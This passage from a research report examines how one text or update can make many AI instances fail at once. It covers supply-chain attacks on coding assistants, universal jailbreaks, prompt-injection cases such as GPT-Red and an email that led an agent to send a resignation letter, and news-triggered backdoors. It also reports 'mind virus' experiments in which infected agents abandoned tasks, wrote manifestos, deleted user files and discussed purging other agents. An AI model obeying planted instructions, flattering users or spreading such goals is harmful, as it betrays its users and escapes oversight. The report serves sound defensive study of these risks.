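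Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). That total covers every version, so it is only an upper limit on how many people received the compromised one. No agent seems to have acted on the text. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. The instructions apparently never reached a model, so the case doesn't show whether models would have followed them.

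The bad version came out on 17 July. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July and released a clean version the next day, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*. Amazon also withdrew the bad version, but installed copies still contained the text until their owners updated.

A month later, attackers did get instructions to working agents. Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it, which stayed available for four hours (Strumpflohner, 2025, *S1ngularity*). The packages stole passwords and access keys with ordinary code. They also looked for AI coding tools on the victim's machine, such as Claude or Gemini, and asked them to find and list sensitive files.

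GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) examined data leaked from 1,079 compromised systems. The malware had tried to use AI tools on 366 of them, and on 95 of those (26%) the tools produced the list. On many of the others the tools refused, sometimes objecting that the request looked like an attempt to harvest credentials.

The 26% figure does not measure uptake. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases and gives several reasons for the failures. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Gemini refused less often, but in nearly a quarter of its runs a default setting kept it inside the current working folder. Some tools had no credit or no valid login, so the model may never have read the request. Other tools followed the request but listed only harmless files belonging to Nx itself. The attackers also used at least three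 versions of the request, and one change of wording led to more refusals.

The agents added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI searches had turned up, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. It is debatable whether the agents that obeyed were misaligned in any deeper sense, because the request reached them as if their own user had typed it. The case is still the best measurement available of one instruction reaching many people's agents within hours, and it suggests that differences between models, settings and accounts can make such an attack much less effective.

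Removing the packages did not undo the harm. Almost 90% of the stolen access keys for GitHub, the code-hosting site, still worked more than a day after it had taken down the leaked data. The attackers used such keys to make private code collections public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these collections, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

### Larger attacks in 2026

In 2026 attackers targeted the configuration files of AI coding tools on a larger scale. In one wave on 19 May, they compromised 323 software packages across 639 malicious versions and used the tools' startup settings, according to Hive Security (2026). In June, a worm (a program that copies itself) planted configuration files for four coding tools in shared code projects. It reached 73 Microsoft projects, according to Fogel's *Your agents answer to Hades* (2026). GitHub disabled those 73 within hours, and the worm compromised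 at least 113 projects in all, according to LucidShark's *Miasma Worm* (2026).

These attacks show how widely a shared file can spread, but they are weak evidence about misalignment. The planted files made the coding tools start an ordinary program that stole credentials, so the model had no chance to comply or refuse. The same was true of a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension that appeared on 29 October in a marketplace run by Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. The copy contained a conventional backdoor and stayed up for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). At most 5,000 users were affected, according to Cursor's *Security notice*.

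LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes a smaller case in February, in which a compromised version of Cline, another coding assistant, installed a second AI agent called OpenClaw on developers' machines without their consent. StepSecurity recorded about 4,000 downloads in the nearly eight hours before the maintainers withdrew it. An attacker who can install the same agent on thousands of machines could presumably also choose its instructions.

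Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* describes coding assistants' configuration files as deliberate targets. Some of these files also hold the standing instructions that agents read at the start of each session, so an attacker could use the same access to plant a trigger instead of a program. Whether agents refuse would then matter again, as it did with Nx. Security software might also find it harder to recognise a trigger written as an ordinary project rule than a program that steals passwords.

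### The CrowdStrike outage

One bad file can crash millions of machines, even with no AI involved. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, sent out a small data file that made Windows crash. A bug in the company's check for such files let it through, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then hit about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Machines that kept crashing could not stay online long enough to receive the correction and needed a workaround. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the affected software's installations running again.

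CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent data files of this kind to everyone at once. An AI company could easily do something similar, testing new weights for months but only quickly reviewing a new line in the system prompt. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such files in stages too, a safeguard discussed in *Noticing and stopping a failure that hits many instances at once*.

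### When the weights change instead

A sudden change in every instance's behaviour can have a cause other than an edit to a shared text. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

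OpenAI confirmed that a system prompt line asking the model to match the user's "vibe" did not cause this behaviour. From outside, it had looked like a prompt failure, and even an OpenAI employee at first described it as one. Willison initially blamed the line after comparing the old and new system prompts. His guess was reasonable, since xAI later traced Grok's behaviour to a rather similar line.

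The problem came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

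Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The next day it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about four days.

Removing the suspect text is a fairly good way to tell whether a failure comes from the text or from the model's weights. If the behaviour stops, as it did with Grok in July, the text was at least part of the cause. If it continues, the weights are the likelier source, and the operator can't fix the fault by deleting a line. OpenAI could roll back to an earlier version because that version did not have the fault to the same degree. A rollback would have given users another faulty version if a hidden fault had been present in several generations of the model, which the shared weaknesses of the Claude judges suggest is possible.

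### How quickly operators undid the damage

An operator's text reaches nearly every instance of the product and takes effect as soon as instances load the new version. The number of instances affected then depends almost entirely on how many respond to it. Because the text is in one place, the operator can undo the change for everyone by editing or withdrawing it. In these cases, that took between 78 minutes (CrowdStrike) and about a week (Amazon Q).

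How long a failure lasts seems to depend on how visible it is. Grok's replies were public and offensive, and CrowdStrike's customers saw blue screens. The malicious text in Amazon Q lasted longest, and it did nothing users would notice. Eight or so incidents are too few to establish a rule, and attackers who steal credentials also try to stay hidden. But a shared instruction that made every email assistant slightly less honest about one subject could plausibly last far longer than one that made them praise Hitler.

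Central control also works best while the text stays on the operator's own servers. xAI could change the text it gave Grok on X without asking users to do anything, but Amazon had to rely on programmers to update their copies. The web page that gave Grok 4 its surname was outside xAI's control, so the company could only tell the model to ignore it. Deleting a bad instruction also does not take back passwords that instances have already leaked or posts they have already published.

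## Viral jailbreaks and texts that many agents read

Text from outside the company reaches some instances and not others. People paste some of it into conversations, and agents come across the rest in emails, web pages and code projects. The operator does not choose this text and may not know that its instances are reading it. One such text can cause simultaneous misalignment only if many instances read it at about the same time and it gives them a common goal. The jailbreaks that spread most widely usually don't give instances a common goal.

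### Universal jailbreaks and how well models resist them

A jailbreak goes viral when someone posts a prompt that works and thousands of other people paste it into their own chats. Those people want different things from the model, so the prompt has to be universal, meaning it works for many requests. It reaches more people if it also works on several companies' models.

Early jailbreaks took a lot of human ingenuity and broke easily. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) showed that a computer could automatically find jailbreaks that work across many requests. Their program repeatedly changed a suffix, a string of text added to the end of a request, to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The team optimised the suffix on many harmful requests and two small open models at once. It also worked on the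 public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which the team had not used in the search.

Three years later, resistance to such prompts varied widely between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into complete jailbreaks and tried them on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

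| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching.

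The zeros cover only fixed prompts, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

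Resistance also depends on the topic. The institute's Xander Davies reported that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). Companies have put most work into the areas where one answer could help someone kill many people. A text that leads assistants to deceive their users may therefore meet much weaker defences than these tests suggest.

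The most recent figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Providers are also more likely to patch a jailbreak once it becomes popular. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts they collected because they expected exact copies to work less well once providers had patched the widely circulated ones. The underlying trick often still works in new wording. But if people have to keep rewriting a prompt to keep it working, instances will read many different versions over a period of weeks, which makes them less likely to fail at the same time.

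### A thousand users, a thousand purposes

Suppose a thousand people paste the same working jailbreak on the same evening. One wants a phishing email, another wants instructions for picking a lock, and another wants a story that the model would normally refuse to write. This is a common-cause failure, because one shared text made all thousand instances drop their safety rules, and the company may well see a jump in misuse. But each instance serves the person who pasted the prompt, so their work doesn't advance any larger plan.

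This is partly because a universal jailbreak works whatever the user asks for, so it has to leave the choice of task to the user. Zou and colleagues' suffix is an extreme example, a string of characters attached to someone else's request.

The users could share a purpose, for instance if an online campaign urged supporters to jailbreak their assistants and flood one company with fake complaints. This would be coordinated misuse by humans, with the instances as their tools. It could do a lot of damage, though people could do some of that damage without AI.

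A jailbreak could also include an instruction that benefits its author, such as recommending a certain investment whenever money comes up. People paste long prompts without reading them closely, so many instances could follow this instruction while otherwise serving their users. It is unclear how well this would work, partly because users who share jailbreaks tend to experiment with them and might notice the instruction. But people have already passed around a different kind of text that gave chatbots something like a shared set of interests.

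### The persona seeds of 2025

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users came to believe that they had awakened a conscious being in the chatbot. Adele Lopez searched their posts on Reddit and a few other sites and described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Different users described similar characters, which wrote manifestos about consciousness and recursion, argued for AI rights, and returned so often to the image of a spiral that Lopez named them Spiral Personas.

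In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a "seed", a short prompt that someone else had posted to bring out such a persona. Users and their chatbots then wrote new seeds together, tested them and posted them. Most seeds resembled a jailbreak with a description of the persona added, sometimes wrapped in odd pseudocode. People also moved personas to other companies' chatbots, often at the chatbot's suggestion, and most large models could sustain the persona.

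Unlike an ordinary jailbreak, a seed specifies who the instance should be and what it should care about. This makes seeds the best available test of whether a text that people copy by hand can give many instances the same stance. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and got the right kind of persona about half the time, even though users complained that this model was less prone to such behaviour. If that rate is roughly right, it is high for texts written by amateurs.

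The evidence is weak. Lopez tried only "a few" seeds and judged the results by their general feel. The accounts came from a hand search of people who post about their chatbots in public, so nobody can tell what share of users pasted a seed or what share of those got nothing from it. Many of the users wanted a persona to appear, and a model that plays along is arguably just being too agreeable. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, says the talk of parasites had been mostly descriptive and asks what it predicts.

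The main cause may have been the weights that the instances shared, as with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o released in April 2025, and the seeds perhaps made an existing tendency easier to bring out. Lopez found almost nothing matching the pattern before January 2025 and then a sudden boom at the start of April, and suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March set it off. Some users were upset that strangers seemed to have copied the insights they had reached with their own chatbot, which suggests that similar personas had appeared independently. In Lopez's view, GPT-4o was nearly the only model that produced these personas without being asked.

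The personas' interests were more alike than their actions. Some wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, but each tended to make up its own protocols and doctrines, and Lopez found these attempts silly and unrealistic. A few personas opposed the spiral idea, apparently because their users did. The user still influenced the instance's goals even when a text supplied its character.

A commenter on the post questions the comparison with parasites, arguing that people spread the texts because of what they believe about them. In the commenter's view, someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf, and no one can predict which texts will spread without considering such beliefs. Lopez replied that the users' good motives don't affect whether the personas act as parasites.

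If the commenter is right that every copy of a seed needs a willing person to paste it, the text can spread only as fast as people become convinced, which took months in 2025. These people also kept their personas going by saving descriptions of them, which Lopez calls "spores", and using them to bring the characters back in new chats. The resulting stance lasted a long time in a scattered group of conversations, rather than appearing briefly in a very large number at once.

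### One email, many assistants

A prompt injection does not need a willing user, and its author chooses the goal. If a thousand assistants obey the same malicious email, they all pursue the sender's goal, whereas a viral jailbreak does not supply a shared goal. The open questions are how many agents read the text and how many of them obey.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing with hidden instructions for AI agents to choose it regardless of what the user asked for. If the listing is on a popular site, the agents of everyone looking for an apartment in that city may read it. A code project that many programmers use could similarly expose their coding agents, which can often run commands, to hidden instructions.

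OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack by email. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to find weaknesses in the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The attacker put a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read that email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but doubts anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

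OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, is much stronger. OpenAI trained it together with a group of defending models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios that were not part of its training and that human testers had also attempted. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%.

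By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection test, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

That is a large improvement, though some of it may be specific to the attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against. Resistance to indirect injection, where the hostile instruction sits in outside material, is a more relevant measure for text that an agent finds while working. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests.

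An injection success rate that would please a security team testing a single agent can still affect many people when millions of agents read the same text. Suppose a marketing email reaches 5 million inboxes whose assistants all run on one model, and it contains a hidden instruction to forward private documents to the sender. If 0.05% of the assistants obey, the sender receives documents from 2,500 people. At 2.87%, the rate at which GPT-6 Sol failed on indirect injections, the number is about 143,500.

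However, these rates are averages over many different attacks, and an attacker can choose which one to send. If one injection in 2,000 fooled every instance and the rest fooled none, an attacker who could test privately would need about 2,000 tries on average to find it. The real pattern is probably less extreme. One type of injection that GPT-Red discovered, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%".

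An attack practised on a copy of an AI agent can work on the real one. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, and then attack the real agent. The real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Anyone with an account can practise on a public model in much the same way, since it runs on the same weights as the agents they want to attack. OpenAI says its monitors can catch people who develop injections on its platform, but an attacker could spread the work over many accounts or test on a similar open model.

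According to OpenAI, attackers had made little use of the technique by November 2025. The closest known case of many agents reading one outside text and acting on it is described in *The 2026 message boards: hundreds of agents join one attack*. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-agent case in which one crafted email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to send an attacker everything it had access to in that session. To target many agents, an attacker with such an email would only need to send it to more people.

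Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also describe a trick that could keep a malicious page online longer. A website can often recognise that a visitor is an AI agent and show it a different version of the page. Human visitors then see nothing odd, and neither do security scanners unless the site takes them for agents. People would have to detect the trigger from the agents' later behaviour.

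### Traps for whole populations of agents

Some texts could influence many agents at once without making any of them disobey. Franklin and colleagues call these systemic traps. An attacker plants something that agents with similar training will probably react to in the same way, and the harm comes from their all reacting together. A fake news headline might lead thousands of financial agents to sell the same shares. An unusually attractive source of data might draw so many agents that the website hosting it crashes.

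In both examples, each agent could be doing what its user wants. Selling after bad news is often sensible, and safety training gives a model no reason to refuse. A far larger share of agents could therefore act on such a text than on an injection that has to override the user's instructions. Agents that do so have been deceived but are not misaligned. The problem is that so many of them make the same decision at the same time. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants a crash, but one who wants agents to keep working against their users would need something more.

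Franklin and colleagues at DeepMind point to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. One large automated sell order set it off, and trading programs then reacted to one another's trades faster than people could respond. Those programs were much simpler than language models, and their reactions depended on prices that they all continuously monitored. Agents that manage ordinary people's savings would differ in their holdings, instructions and limits, which should weaken the effect. The researchers describe systemic traps as more theoretical than most others on their list, and expect them to appear as more agents take part in the economy.

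A public signal can also coordinate agents that already have a reason to act together. Game theorists call such a signal a correlation device. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. They suggest that an attacker could steer such programs by manipulating a public index of demand.

### News that every instance meets in the same week

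News is the most widely shared outside input, and it can act as a trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when reading news from after their training. Nearly all current news is newer than a released model's training, so the trigger would be present from the first day of release. Every instance that follows current affairs would encounter it within the same week, while an instance working on a spreadsheet might never encounter it. Tests before release could easily miss the problem, because testers have no real news from the future and would have to invent some convincing enough to set off the behavior.

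An operator could not remove news headlines that act as a trigger the way it could remove a bad line from a system prompt. The headlines would be genuine, newspapers would word them differently, and users would be asking about them. The operator would have to keep its agents away from the news or replace the model's weights.

But Price and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose. Their work shows that a model's weights can contain such a rule, but gives no reason to think ordinary training often produces one. Someone with access to the training process could presumably plant one too, so sabotage is a more likely cause than accident.

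Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe model, which misbehaved when a user mentioned a fishing trip, comes closest to an example of an accidental trigger. A similar fault that appeared only in conversations about bank failures might go almost unnoticed for years, then affect thousands of conversations the week a large bank failed, when people would be relying on the advice. Nobody seems to have reported such a case in a commercial model.

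### How close together the readings fall

The number of assistants that hold a stance at the same time also depends on how close together they read the outside text. If each of the 2,500 assistants that obeyed the marketing email holds the stance for ten minutes, about 17 hold it at any one moment when they read the email over the course of a day, and about 400 when they all read it within an hour.

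Email is probably the way an outsider could get many agents to read the same text most nearly at the same time. A sender can deliver millions of copies within minutes or hours, and assistants that sort mail as it arrives will read them almost immediately. Assistants that wait for a request will read them whenever their users next ask. If assistants prepare a daily summary at a fixed hour, many would read the email at about the same time, at least within a time zone.

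The reach of a trigger on a web page is harder to predict. Search engines direct agents to a few highly ranked pages, so a trigger on one of them could reach a large share of the agents researching a common question. But those agents search at different times, phrase their searches differently and may get different results depending on where their users live. Agents would read a breaking news story much closer together in time than a page of restaurant reviews.

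Caching, which means storing a copy of a page to avoid fetching it again, can delay or prolong agents' exposure to a trigger. While an AI company's servers hold an old, harmless copy, agents that rely on it are safe from a newly added trigger. Once the servers store the new version, every agent that opens the page may get the trigger, even after the website's owner has deleted it.

An attacker might tighten the timing by telling each agent to wait and act at a set hour. The plan would again depend on persistence, because the agent would have to save the instruction in a calendar, a scheduled task or its memory, and a later instance would have to read and obey it. Users and security teams could also find the saved instruction before the hour arrived.

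## Messages that agents pass on to one another

A trigger that instances pass on to one another needs only one initial reader, whereas an email sender needs 5 million addresses to reach 5 million inboxes. The trigger can also end up in contexts that its author couldn't reach. Several experiments show that triggers can spread this way, but also that the spread fails easily. The best search for such spread on a public social network for agents found no case that clearly got past the first hop.

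### When a trigger spreads and when it dies out

*Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* (Elgan) describes an early example, a self-replicating prompt called Morris II. Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. They named it after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988.

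How far such a trigger spreads depends on how often its carriers pass it on and how quickly they lose it. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) models this with the mathematics of infectious disease. Each round of the model pairs the agents at random, one as questioner and the other as answerer. If only the questioner carries the trigger, the answerer picks it up with probability b. Each carrier also loses the trigger with probability g during the round.

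Let s be the share of agents that carry the trigger. A pair consists of a carrying questioner and a clean answerer with probability s × (1 − s), and there is one pair for every two agents. In a large population, therefore,

change in s per round = b × s × (1 − s) / 2 − g × s.

While carriers are rare, nearly every answerer is clean, so each carrier creates b/2 new carriers per round. It remains a carrier for 1/g rounds on average, so it creates about b/(2g) in total. If that total is more than one (b > 2g), the trigger spreads until the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2g/b; otherwise, the trigger dies out.

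| Chance of passing it on (b) | Chance of losing it (g) | New carriers per carrier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | Share settles at 75% |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.75 | Trigger dies out |

In the first case, a trigger that starts in one agent out of a million takes about 38 rounds to reach 75,000 agents, and then only 15 more to reach 675,000. For most of that time it is rare and hard to notice. The formula describes averages, though, and with these numbers the trigger has about a one in six chance of disappearing because the first few carriers happen to lose it too soon.

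In the second case, the trigger can still do harm by spreading before it dies out. One carrier creates 0.75 new carriers on average, those create another 0.56, and so on, for an average total of four including the first. An attacker who got the trigger into 1,000 contexts by other means would therefore reach about 4,000 in total.

### A million simulated agents

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on up to a million simulated agents, all running LLaVA-1.5. Each agent had a text history and an album of recent images. In every chat, the questioner made a plan, retrieved the album image that best matched the plan, and sent it to the answerer with a question. The software then saved the image in the answerer's album.

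The attackers altered an image so that the retrieval step would choose it regardless of the plan and both agents would respond to it with harmful text. They put it in one agent's album and did nothing more. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents carried it and were producing harmful questions and answers. Population size makes little difference to the time required. With b at 1 and g at 0, infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

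The simulation left out most of what would slow a trigger's spread in practice. Every agent ran the same model, with only a different name and personality in its prompt, and no operator monitored them. Each agent talked to a random partner in every round, had no other tasks, and lost the image only when newer ones pushed it out of its album.

The largest simplification is that the software copied the image, so the agents did not have to choose to pass it on. For a text message to spread, an agent that reads it has to take it seriously, write it down and later decide to tell someone else, and the chain can break at any of these steps. The threshold applies to text as well, but the figure of 27 rounds probably doesn't. Gu and colleagues noted that any defence that keeps b at or below 2g will eventually end an outbreak, but they left open how to build one.

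### Six coding agents, one of them infected

Two years later, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied spread by persuasion. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. Five of them took tasks from a queue and could write files, run commands, message one another and keep notes in a private memory file. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an idea and an urge to spread that idea. The researchers tried two fairly benign ideas, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems, and two misaligned ones, the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of one country.

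It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the team searched for it by trial and error. Kimi K2.5, an open model, rewrote the prompts over about nine generations, and the best spreaders in each generation became the basis for the next. (Claude models refused to do the rewriting.)

After 30 turns, the software warned the five coding agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them one last chance to record what mattered to them. A separate model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the idea, counted as an infection. This threshold is strict because it excludes passing mentions, but the score reflects what an agent wrote about its goals, which is not quite the same as what it would do.

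The benign ideas spread in nearly every model. The AI supremacy idea spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini, because the team optimised the misaligned prompts against that model alone after making no progress with Haiku.

Infection rates depended heavily on which agents could message each other. In one version, the infected agent could message all five others. In another, it could message only one, which would then have to persuade the rest. Infection rates were low in the second version because the idea usually spread no further than the first agent it reached. This may be partly because the team had optimised the prompts for the first version, where one persuasive sender was enough.

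Infected Gemini agents dropped their assigned work and wrote manifestos into the project's files. Some wrote scripts to copy the text into more files or display it whenever a new session started. More serious steps were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent sent commands to the internal service that holds its cloud machine's settings. The agents often discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined, and some of these conversations were between two agents that had both started out uninfected. A shared idea was therefore enough to produce some joint action, though none of it caused damage outside the sandbox.

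### Chains of agents that forget

The second experiment studied larger, looser networks in which agents meet only briefly. In each session, software started two agents, let each take ten turns, then erased both contexts and kept only the agents' files. An agent here outlasts any single model instance, because each session starts a new instance.

The setup imitated OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Each agent had two files it could edit: an empty memory file and SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and goals. The software inserts SOUL.md into the system prompt at the start of every session. The first agent had the mind virus in its SOUL.md file. After each session, a model judged whether the other agent's files now contained the idea together with instructions likely to make it spread the idea. The infected agents then met a new batch of clean ones, for up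 to ten hops.

Some ideologies lasted all ten hops, but many changed. In one chain, the belief in American dominance gradually turned into a belief that the agents depended on ordinary Linux computers. In another, the agents dropped a call for AI rights and kept only its custom of greeting the next agent as a fellow mind. The infection rate did not fall as the content faded, so counting carriers would have greatly overstated how many agents still held the original goal. In the trial-and-error search, having each agent copy at least part of the text word for word remedied this drift.

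Over longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues saw some evidence that the text adapted, with versions that spread better replacing others. (Alex Mallen's argument about goals that spread themselves comes up in *What many briefly misaligned instances could do together*.)

The team also tried five triggers that called for an action. The search found versions of four that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The four actions were writing a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool so that it marked the user's files, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. The fifth trigger, which would have leaked secrets, had some success on Gemini but never spread on Haiku.

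Haiku never spread a misaligned ideology in these chains, but it deleted files when the message described the deletion as routine tidying of a shared machine. This suggests that a model's resistance depends more on how harmful a request looks than on how much harm it would do. An agent fooled in this way has not adopted a hostile goal, but the user still loses the files.

Resistance also differed between models, and capability does not explain the differences. Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the trigger was already in its SOUL.md file. It removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant unless its file was blank. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to the AI supremacy idea, was about as susceptible to the action triggers as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

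Idle agents with no defined character were the easiest to infect. Agents with coding tasks spread the trigger less, mainly because they focused on the work and did not mention it. A strong personality did not protect an agent. For example, one with a pirate character installed the software and promised in pirate dialect to pass the instructions on. When the prompt described the meeting as part of a social network for agents, the agents trusted each other less and infections dropped considerably.

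Many of the evolved texts sound like the Spiral Personas that Lopez found among ChatGPT users, with the same talk of consciousness, resonance and survival across resets. This style comes largely from Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the texts, rather than from selection, since the model used most of these themes about as often in its first drafts, before any selection. The style may still help the texts spread a little, because the misaligned ones generally spread less well after the team removed it.

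### Files that every later session reloads

For anyone who runs such agents, the most useful result is that the trigger spread more often from agents that had it in SOUL.md. In the action experiments, 88% of infected agents had it there, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The other 12% had it only in other files and infected 17%. The agents that this second group met were no more suspicious. In 68% of these meetings, transmission failed because of the infected agent, which often overlooked the instructions in its files or saw no reason to follow them.

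Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that a mind virus will tend to grow exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infecting any one of them. The threshold is about two agents with SOUL.md and about six with other files. Operators could probably make spread much harder by preventing agents from editing the file that goes into their system prompt, though the agents would then adapt less well to their users.

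A short-lived stance can persist when it is saved in a file that is later reloaded. Something similar can happen inside one long task. When an agent has nearly filled its context, the software has it summarize the work so far, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. Willison highlights a report from OpenAI that some of its models in training had written prompt injections for themselves into these summaries. The instructions passed only between contexts of the same agent, not to other agents. But the weakness is the same, because text that an agent wrote earlier comes back as seemingly trustworthy background.

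### A short warning stops almost all of it

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added one paragraph to SOUL.md, in which they explained that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. They used the first version they generated, without refining it.

None of the action triggers spread among agents that had this warning. In many cases, the protected agent also persuaded the infected one to clean up its own file. In the epidemic formula, the warning lowers b almost to zero and raises g, so it is the kind of practical defence that Gu and colleagues lacked.

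The team repeated the search against Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning, looking for a trigger that would spread despite it. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no trigger got beyond the first hop, even though the model writing the triggers knew about the warning and could read the failed conversations. This seems to be because text spreads reliably only if it openly and repeatedly asks agents to pass it on, and an agent can easily recognise that request once someone has described it.

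This is strong evidence about one model and one fairly simple search method. The team did not try a trigger built on a good jailbreak, which might get an agent to ignore the warning. They also tested only short sessions, while real agents would have to keep the warning in mind through very long contexts.

The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They are expensive to make, often fail on other models, and are fairly easy to defend against. Making a harmful one also requires a kind of jailbreak, so work on preventing jailbreaks also helps prevent harmful mind viruses. Attackers often don't need one anyway. When agents share a machine, an attacker who takes over one agent can reach the files of all of them, and on a social network, flooding the site with posts is simpler than making a mind virus.

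The judgement seems fair for 2026, but two of the reasons for it could weaken as companies use more specialised agents. An attacker might be able to email the agent that answers customers but not the one that makes payments, so a message passed from the first agent could be the attacker's only way to reach the second. Once many agents carry a trigger, the company would also have to clean nearly all of them at once, because any it missed could infect the others again.

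### OpenAI's self-replicating prompt injections

Papadopoulos and colleagues designed their triggers to spread. In June 2026, while hardening GPT-5.6 against attacks, OpenAI found that its automated attackers could get agents to copy an ordinary-looking injection as a side effect of a normal office task. It published the finding on 25 September as *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*.

A GPT-Red-style attacker was trained with an added goal. According to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an injection had to achieve its usual aim and also make the target model repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. The training tasks focused on connectors, the links that give an agent access to services such as email and calendars.

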